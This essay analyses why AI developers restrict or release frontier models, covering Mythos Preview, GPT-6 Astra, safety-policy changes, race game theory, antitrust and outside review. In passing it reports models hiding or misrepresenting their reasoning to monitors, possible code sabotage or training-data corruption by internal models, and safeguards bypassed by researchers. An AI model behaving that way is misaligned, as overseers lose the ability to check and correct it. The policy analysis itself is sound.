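There is some evidence for both effects. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, in which case other people would bear most of the harm. Users also seem to get benefits they are not charged for, because competition has pushed prices down. According to the prospectus, Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. But the benefit is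 not guaranteed. A consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month.

### What the model leaves out

Measuring connection with a single number leaves out large differences between tools. Reading a calendar is much less dangerous than paying invoices, so a developer could offer thousands of harmless connections and refuse a few risky ones. Customers also decide which accounts to connect. If they understand the risk to themselves, they will pay less for a dangerous agent, and the developer will bear some of that harm through lower prices. Strangers whose data the agent leaks have no such influence on the price.

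The developer in the model can reduce harm only by connecting less, but a real developer can also add safeguards. Suppose that for $5 million it could halve the expected harm, to 30k². If it bore all the harm, it would buy the safeguards and raise k from 0.45 to 0.63, increasing its payoff from $22.7 million to $26.3 million. The total for everyone would rise to $57.5 million, more than any level of connection could achieve without safeguards. A developer that bore a tenth of the harm would not buy them, because its payoff would fall from $44.6 million to $42.2 million. Full responsibility would still lead to too little connection, since the best level with safeguards is 0.94, but the total would be much higher than under 10% responsibility.

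The model also assumes that the developer knows how much harm to expect. A real developer could misjudge the risk even if it had to pay for all the harm, as the break-in at Hugging Face suggests. The model leaves out competition too, although a developer that restricts its AI models may lose customers to one that does not.

Finally, the developer in the model cares only about money. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its original prospectus, states that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A developer that took this duty seriously would act as if it bore a larger share of the harm than the law makes it pay. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the prospectus plays down the danger and the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety. But companies write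 prospectuses to attract investors, so the tone is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do. Its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a share with no claim on profits, which should make it hard for other investors to force them to connect Claude more widely.

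## When do developers hold a model back?

Developers usually earn more by selling a model widely and connecting it to more software, but they sometimes choose not to. OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages in 2019. Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies in 2025 and kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale in 2026, and OpenAI limited parts of GPT-6 Astra later that year. Fear of misuse explains much of the decision to impose these restrictions, but the developers usually had commercial reasons too.

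### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt with several passable paragraphs of news or fiction. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it first published only a small version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

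OpenAI used the delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model to gather evidence. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, and the full model scored 6.91, barely above the next-largest version's 6.72. OpenAI also said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then the delay was achieving little, because two computer scientists from Brown University had published their own copy of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

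Neither prices nor a shortage of computing power can explain why OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2 in 2019. The company had no paid API until 2020, and the model could run on a single graphics card. Critics suspected that OpenAI wanted publicity, since it had briefed journalists before the launch and later that year created a for-profit arm and accepted a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. But OpenAI would not have needed to fund nine months of research into misuse if it had only wanted attention.

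### What different motives would lead a developer to do

By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had large businesses, which made their motives harder to infer. The table shows how a developer would probably behave if it had only one motive.

| Motive | Who would get the model first | What would end the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of misuse | People who can repair what the model could attack | Better safeguards or repaired software |
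| Liability | Customers who accept the risk by contract | Insurance or legal protection |
| Reputation | Well-known partners who will talk about it | Enough publicity, or a rival's launch |
| Scarce computing power | Customers who pay most for each hour of computing | New data centres |
| Protection against copying | Customers unlikely to train a rival model | Defences against copying, or a newer model |
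| Higher prices | The highest bidders, for any use | A price cut, once eager buyers have paid |
| Government goodwill | Agencies and companies that officials favour | Official approval |

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers could use them. Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview* reports 12 founding organisations and roughly 40 vetted operators of critical infrastructure.

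Anthropic attributed its decision largely to the model's hacking skills. It thought the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would remain low even if it sold the model to everyone, though it was substantially uncertain about this.

Fear of misuse is a good explanation for the choice of partners and the restriction to security work. A developer looking for the highest bidders would have had no reason to stop a bank from paying to use Mythos for accounting.

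The way the limit ended is also consistent with this explanation. Willison's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* quotes a statement in which Anthropic said it did not plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale, but hoped to release models of that class once it could block their most dangerous outputs. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. Two months later, it released Fable 5 with safeguard classifiers.

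Anthropic released Fable 5 when most of the known software flaws were probably still unpatched. According to WaveSpeed, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws disclosed to them by 22 May, or about 6%, and Fable 5 came out 18 days later. The release therefore depended on safeguards, which Amazon's researchers partly bypassed within days.

### Was Mythos's hacking ability overstated?

Fear of misuse is a less convincing motive if Mythos was no more dangerous than models already on sale. Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, said in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) that the model was "a real technical advance" but that the reaction went beyond the evidence. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber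 was as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence and distinguishes finding flaws from exploiting them. An attacker needs to do both. For example, someone might notice a line of code that could corrupt a computer's memory, but to exploit it they must work out exactly what input would corrupt the memory in a way that lets them run their own code.

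To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five). These intervals overlap, so Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain. But in one simulated network built by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute also found a significant improvement on multi-step attacks.

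Epoch traced some of the disagreement to confusion between two versions of the model. Some comparisons used an early version very close to GPT-5.5, but Glasswing partners received a much stronger one. Several older benchmarks could not show the difference because both models scored near the maximum.

It is less clear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws. Epoch counted publicly recorded flaws rated high or critical at 21 notable organisations that had used the model. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered Glasswing partners up to $100 million in credits, so they may have found more because they searched more. The security startup AISLE says some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in millions of lines of code.

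Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Epoch infers that earlier AI tools had already found the flaws Mythos would have found. Curl is also among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so it may have had few flaws left for any model to find. Other partners, such as Cloudflare, reported few false alarms, which saves time checking results.

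Epoch concluded that Mythos was a large advance in exploiting software vulnerabilities and that selling such abilities widely would have forced companies to patch software much faster. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose video about Mythos had drawn complaints of alarmism, was less sure and put the chance at 50/50 in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* Even on the less alarming estimates, Anthropic had good reason to be cautious, because it could widen access later.

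### Computing power and prices

Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) describes sceptics who suspected this, and adds that Anthropic said its motive was purely safety. OpenAI had raised the same suspicion with investors in April, in a memo described by The Edge Singapore. The memo is weak evidence of Anthropic's motive because it presented OpenAI's larger supply of computing power as an advantage over Anthropic, and it cited the technology analyst Ben Thompson for the claim about Mythos.

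Anthropic did have trouble keeping its services online that spring. But developers usually ration computing power through prices and rate limits, which don't require knowing what a customer wants the model for. When Anthropic limited subscribers' access to Fable 5 in June, it openly gave capacity as the reason.

Even if a shortage of computing power did not lead Anthropic to restrict Mythos, it could have made the restriction cheap. Suppose a developer is already using all its computers and earns $80 million a day. If a new model would earn 10% more from the same computers, delaying it for nine weeks costs $504 million. But if the new model needs twice the computing power for each answer and customers will pay only twice as much, the delay costs nothing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that withholding Mythos hurt the company commercially. Outsiders cannot tell how large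 the loss was without knowing how much computing power Mythos used.

Partners paid more than the public later did. Claude Fast gives the partner price as $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, while Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, gives Fable 5's price as $10 and $50. An agent that read 1.8 million tokens and wrote 60,000 while checking a month of invoices would have cost $52.50 at the first price and $21 at the second. Companies often charge eager customers a high price first and cut it later, so this pattern fits the price motive, but the free credits and the ban on uses other than security do not.

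### Lawsuits and goodwill

It is hard to tell whether fear of liability leads developers to hold models back, because a company worried about lawsuits has little reason to say so. If liability were the main motive, developers would probably be most careful with products that had already led to claims. Yet ChatGPT stayed on sale, even though families are suing OpenAI over ordinary conversations with it. Liability may still have made Anthropic more cautious about Mythos, since a hospital disabled by an attack that used the model could claim large damages.

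Anthropic also had reason to seek the government's goodwill, because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk in February. It gave government organisations access to Mythos Preview for testing before the announcement. If it hoped for better treatment in return, it gained little. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, and the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos on 3 September, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Anthropic may still have been seeking goodwill when it gave that access.

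### Copying and Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic's terms already barred customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended the bar to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. The new rule covers any organisation whose owners control it from a country Anthropic does not serve, including one more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there. A firm in Singapore that is 60% owned by a company in Beijing would lose access even if all its staff and customers were in Singapore.

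TRT Afrika's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) called the ban the first public move by a major US AI company to block customers because of who owned them, and said it could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $1.4 billion, so losing $300 million a year, for example, would have cut its sales by about 5%.

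In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, Anthropic gave several reasons for its restrictions. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and customers could build products that ultimately serve the military. Customers could also distil Anthropic's models and use the results to compete with American companies. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) mentions only the military and intelligence concerns.

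Distillation threatens Anthropic's profits as well as national security. Thompson writes in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that American laboratories have lost tens of billions of dollars building models that other developers, mostly Chinese, then copy and offer cheaply. The ban also suited the US government, and Anthropic used the announcement of it to argue for strong export controls.

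Fear of misuse, protection against copying and goodwill could each have led Anthropic to adopt this rule, so the rule is weak evidence of which mattered most. It does suggest that Anthropic was willing to give up immediate revenue. Ownership is a crude test for all three purposes, because it excludes a Chinese-owned toy shop that wants help with its bookkeeping, while a laboratory intent on distillation can evade the rule with fake accounts.

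Concern about copying may also have influenced the Mythos decision. Fewer than a hundred known organisations are much easier to monitor than the general public, and Fable 5 launched with a classifier against distillation. But Anthropic could have sold the model to thousands of verified American businesses without much more risk of copying.

### Restraint as marketing

Thompson sympathises with cynics who regard Anthropic's warnings as scare-mongering to promote its models. A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also telling customers and investors how capable the model is. Axios reported that by May, major companies and governments around the world were pressing for access to Mythos and similar models.

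Thompson also argues that Anthropic's safety policies keep turning out to be good for its business. For example, the records it keeps for 30 days to catch misuse would be valuable training data if it dropped its promise not to train on them, and its limits on AI research also hinder competitors. Thompson thinks Anthropic's leaders believe the safety reasons they give, and finds that more worrying than cynicism because people convinced of their own good intentions can justify almost anything.

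The main reply is that a claim can be true even if it also serves as advertising. Epoch's review supports Anthropic's claim about exploitation, and Thompson accepts that the cautious release of Mythos may have been justified. The programmer Simon Willison, who, like many users, could not try the model, thought the risks were credible and the extra time for defenders a reasonable trade-off. Anthropic also made admissions that a marketing department might have left out. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security that would not be acceptable with more capable models.

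The critics' argument also explains announcements of restraint better than it explains actual restraint. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic relaxed some of Fable's safeguards in September and promoted the change, after complaints about refusals and as it prepared to sell shares to the public. If strict safeguards had been good for sales, Anthropic would have had less reason to loosen them. Some of the change may have been better engineering, such as the retrained biology classifier.

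### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had a written policy that required it to be careful with GPT-6 Astra, whereas Anthropic's did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. Under its voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI deploys a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability only after sufficiently reducing the risk. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice.

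In August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its model Astra might warrant a Critical rating for hacking. It slowed the release to run more safety tests, and had paused some training after the break-in at Hugging Face. On 1 September, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

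OpenAI released the model two days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), selected organisations got it first and paying customers were to follow within days. OpenAI limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the restriction would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing flaws.

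Fear of misuse explains why OpenAI restricted these abilities but sold the rest of the model. A shortage of computing power is a poor explanation, because OpenAI planned to offer Astra to all its paying customers almost at once, at the same price as Fable 5. Reputation probably mattered too, since OpenAI had just disclosed an embarrassing accident and, like Anthropic, was trying to reassure regulators and investors before selling shares.

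None of the seven motives in the table fully explains the pause in training. Withholding a model from the public prevents customers from misusing it. But OpenAI was also worried about what its models might do on their own while it built and tested them, and withholding a model does not reduce that danger.

### Models that only the developer uses

A developer that withholds a model usually keeps using it internally. Anthropic used Mythos Preview heavily for coding, generating data and other agent work, in some cases without frequent human involvement. Anthropic did not let the model manage access controls, but the model still had the opportunity to cause most of the harms that worried the company, such as hiding weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of later models. Anthropic judged the overall risk very low, though higher than for any earlier model.

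Weaker internal safeguards add to the danger. OpenAI said its later tests suggested that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

Developers may also hold a model back to use it themselves. A company whose model is the best at AI research may gain more from using it to build the next model than from selling access to it, especially if each answer it sells uses scarce computing power and gives rivals something to copy. Such a company would use its strongest models intensively and sell finished products instead of direct access. In June, Thompson predicted that Anthropic would move toward this approach and justify it as a safety measure.

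By November, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing something similar. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. One such model, a research version of Claude, helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

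Some of these people want future frontier models to stay inside the companies, which could sell products for business, science and mathematics. Others want them to stop training new models. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, keeping the models internal would protect the public from malicious customers but leave the developer relying on systems it cannot properly check. An Anthropic spokesperson agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

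Most of these sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot test the models they describe. The public learned much more about Mythos Preview because Anthropic published a 244-page system card, its first for a model not on general sale, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. But few people outside the partner organisations could check Anthropic's results. Anthropic ran its bug bounty for biology and chemistry safeguards on models already on general sale, so Mythos Preview missed some of the scrutiny a public model would have received.

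A developer may publish nothing about a model it never announces. Even under California's SB 53, developers submit their summaries of the risk from internal use to the state in confidence.

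## Do voluntary limits survive competition?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all promised in their safety frameworks to withhold dangerous models until adequate safeguards are in place. By February 2026 all three had made some of these promises depend on what their rivals do. A developer that restricts a model alone can lose customers to one that does not, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

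### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers have similar models, and each must decide whether to restrict a risky capability or open it to every customer. The payoffs are invented. If both restrict it, each earns 8. If both open it, they compete for the same customers and each earns 5. If only one opens it, that developer earns 10 and the other earns 2. A developer that opens it also expects to lose c through fines, lawsuits or damage to its reputation.

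| | B restricts | B opens |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | A: 8, B: 8 | A: 2, B: 10 − c |
| A opens | A: 10 − c, B: 2 | A: 5 − c, B: 5 − c |

If c is below 2, each developer earns more by opening, whatever the other does. At c = 1, for example, A earns 9 by opening instead of 8 by restricting if B restricts, and 4 instead of 2 if B opens. Both therefore open and earn 4 each, when they could have earned 8 each by both restricting. If c is above 3, each developer earns more by restricting, whatever the other does, so neither needs to trust the other.

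When c is between 2 and 3, each developer restricts if it is confident enough that the other will. At c = 2.5, A earns more by restricting if B restricts (8 against 7.5) and more by opening if B opens (2.5 against 2), so A should restrict only if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to restrict. The confidence A needs is 3 − c. It falls from 90% at c = 2.1 to 10% at c = 2.9, so a fine too small to guarantee restraint can still make it much easier to achieve.

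The reasoning behind this game comes largely from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019). They argue that existing incentives to develop AI responsibly may be too weak and that competition could weaken them further. Their five factors that help companies cooperate correspond closely to the game: trust, a large gain if everyone cooperates (the 8), a small loss from cooperating alone (the 2), a small advantage from defecting alone (the 10) and a large cost if everyone defects (the 5). They assume that companies would gain from cooperating, but leave open whether the problem will arise, which may depend on who develops AI and how many developers there are.

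Companies also compete over many releases, which can make restraint easier. Suppose c is zero and each developer restricts until the other opens, after which both stay open. The first to open gains 2 in that round but loses 3 in every later one. Restricting is the better choice if a developer values each round at least 40% as much as the one before. But each developer must be able to see what the other is doing, and a developer that expects the current race to decide who dominates the industry has little reason to care about later rounds.

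### A race that ends in disaster

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race of this last kind in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, each team in the model has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which determines its chance of avoiding disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the transformative AI first, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

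Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and each cares only about its own chance of winning safely. If the leader is 0.3 ahead in capability, it can choose a safety level of just under 0.3, because at a higher level the other team could overtake it by taking no precautions. The chance of disaster is therefore about 70%, and it would be about 90% if the lead were only 0.1. Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams, greater hostility between them, and better information about one another's capabilities can each increase the danger.

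The percentages are this high because the model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. It also treats safety only as a delay, although some customers will pay more for an AI system that doesn't delete their files.

Even the threat of a very large disaster may not deter both developers if it would hurt them equally. In the two-developer game, suppose that c is zero and that both lose D if either opens. If B opens, A gets 2 − D by restricting and 5 − D by opening, so A does better by opening however large D is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a fuller model and reaches the bleaker conclusion that rivals deploy as if the risk did not exist.

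In the simpler game, though, a larger disaster makes cooperation easier if there is some trust. Each developer needs to be 50% confident that the other will cooperate at D = 5, but only 10% at D = 29. The example also assumes that a second open model adds no danger. If it adds some, A has a further reason to restrict. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

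### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic allowed for looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

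By May 2025, Anthropic had widened the exception. In the main text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still promised to pause training if a model became too capable for its security measures. But it wrote in a footnote that if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", since its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

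In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the general promise to pause. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, describes a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic accepted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The company now recommends industry-wide safeguards that it does not promise to follow alone, and makes narrower commitments that depend on its competitors.

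| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
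| It has no clear lead and at least one close competitor is careless | No specific commitment to delay |

A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that has helped to double the pace of AI progress. The first two commitments therefore do not cover most dangerous models below this threshold. The last row is the situation in which A expects B to open. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in such cases, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. That month it withheld Mythos Preview from general sale, though it had no obligation to. But because Anthropic has not promised to pause in such cases, competitors cannot rely on it to do so.

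People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who pushed for the change, points out that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if others did not make similar commitments. The essay also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone. A critic in the essay's LessWrong discussion replied that if the policy depended on what other companies did, it could have said so directly. The 2025 policy gives each side some support, because it put the promise in the main text and the condition in a footnote.

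Anthropic gave up the promise before any rival had put it in the situation it feared, so competition can weaken a commitment merely because a company expects keeping it to become a disadvantage. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders considered the commitments broken and that some now think such promises are worthless. The view that they are worthless goes too far, since Anthropic made the Mythos decision after it rewrote the policy.

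### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added a similar exception in April 2025. Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it would deploy a model only if safeguards reduced the risk to "medium" or below. The revised version allowed OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception soon after OpenAI published it.

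These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2025 footnote. If two companies both followed OpenAI's rule, neither could lower its safeguards below the other's. A third company with very weak safeguards could still lead both to lower theirs. If its safeguards stopped 40% of attacks, for example, a company whose safeguards stopped 95% could weaken them to stop only 45% and still be more protective. OpenAI would then have to rely on its separate condition about overall risk, which it assesses itself.

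In ordinary safety reviews, OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. This could affect a decision without OpenAI publicly announcing that it had lowered its requirements.

Google DeepMind took a similar position in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In September 2025 it strengthened the framework in other respects, adding harmful manipulation to the risks covered and extending safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

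OpenAI's conduct in 2026 was also more cautious than the rivals clause might suggest. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI accepted the delays and extra computing while its competitors remained free to continue. The break-in had probably raised the loss OpenAI expected from carrying on, which is c in the game, because another accident could have hurt the company itself.

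It is less clear how long such caution will last. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI's reply that the team still existed. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still writing the framework that would make this a rule.

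The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet OpenAI's legal duties in California and the EU, provides firmer grounds for holding OpenAI to a promise. In its rules on accepting risk, the company promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk it judges too high, and makes no exception for what competitors do.

### Calls to slow down

In September 2026, the leaders of several laboratories publicly supported slowing the improvement of frontier models. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised the same access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details needed work.

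Some employees had gone further. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had resigned from Anthropic days earlier and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that tests Anthropic's alignment methods, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

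These statements did not commit any laboratory to a slower pace. If c is below 2, a developer should open even if it believes its rival's promise, so statements alone do not change its choice. In the middle range, statements can help if they are credible. The promise to give evaluators access is more useful than general agreement because an evaluator could discover that a company was not doing what it claimed.

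Amodei thought democracies would slow AI development only so far because they felt a need to stay ahead of China, and he considered the more ambitious forms of global agreement unlikely. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that rivals have agreed to inspections before, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for their missile sites in 1987. Missiles are easier to count than training runs, but inspectors might be able to monitor the large data centres that frontier training requires.

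Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that each laboratory start by publishing who can stop a project and whether anyone has tested that power. A company could do this alone without slowing down, and sharing information about its precautions could build trust. It also would not have to reveal what its models can do, which matters because Armstrong and his co-authors found that learning about rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous.

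### Would an agreement be legal?

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They allege that the leaders' public support for slowing AI down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

American antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but a company can lawfully decide on its own to slow down, even if it expects others to follow. The subscribers must therefore show that the companies agreed, and public expressions of support are weak evidence of an agreement. If the companies did agree, a safety motive might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it could forbid competitive bidding because low prices would lead to dangerous work.

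Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Whether the companies need a waiver depends on what they want to discuss. They can probably share details of a new jailbreak without one, since the Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement not to train larger models before next summer would be much riskier legally because it would limit what the companies sell.

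The game also shows why officials might hesitate to grant a waiver. Each developer earns 8 when both restrict and at most 5 when both open, so an agreement to restrict could raise profits even if it did nothing for safety. Companies could use a slowdown to spend less on computing and stop cutting prices. A waiver could reduce this danger by covering only named safety measures, with officials present at the talks. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

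### Can outsiders check the promises?

Anthropic's 2026 policy introduced regular Risk Reports, which the company aims to have independent experts review. Anthropic redacts the public versions but must disclose in general terms that it has done so. On 20 October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals the company did not intend.

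METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This gives little reassurance about the next model, which will probably be more capable.

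METR's review shows that outside checking can be useful. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving a critic access to them. But a competitor reading only the public report could have trusted the monitoring too much.

This also weakens Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, which applies only when Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make a strong safety case. If METR could not be confident about Anthropic even with access to confidential material, Anthropic will seldom have strong enough evidence about OpenAI or Google for the promise to apply.

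Outside evaluators also depend on staff who will speak to them frankly. On 9 October, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job.

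Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the messages and the policies. A company that tests models for dangerous hacking skills has good reasons to control what information its staff share outside, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could make other employees less willing to speak up. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the case had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. Employees who don't know exactly what the rules allow may tell evaluators as little as possible, which would make Altman's promise of access less valuable. OpenAI could reduce this caution by publishing what its staff may tell evaluators without asking permission.

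### Staying at the frontier

Developers often justify continuing by arguing that less careful rivals would take their place if they stopped. Anthropic adds that a responsible developer that fell behind would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model can support this argument. In the model, a careful developer that leads a careless one by 0.3 can win with a safety level of about 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the careful developer had promised never to go below 0.5, the careless one could win with a level just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster would rise to about 80%.

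A frontier developer can also set an example. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments were asking for such frameworks at the time, so Anthropic's example was probably only part of the reason the other two published theirs.

The strongest reply is that a careful developer also speeds up the race. Suppose the leader is 0.4 ahead of its nearest rival and chooses a safety level of 0.4. A new developer then enters only 0.1 behind the leader. It intends to be careful but is willing to cut precautions to win. The leader must reduce its safety level to about 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 90%. In this case, the risk rises because the new developer is willing to abandon its limits. If it had credibly promised never to go below 0.5, it could not have threatened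 the leader, whose safety level would have stayed at 0.4.

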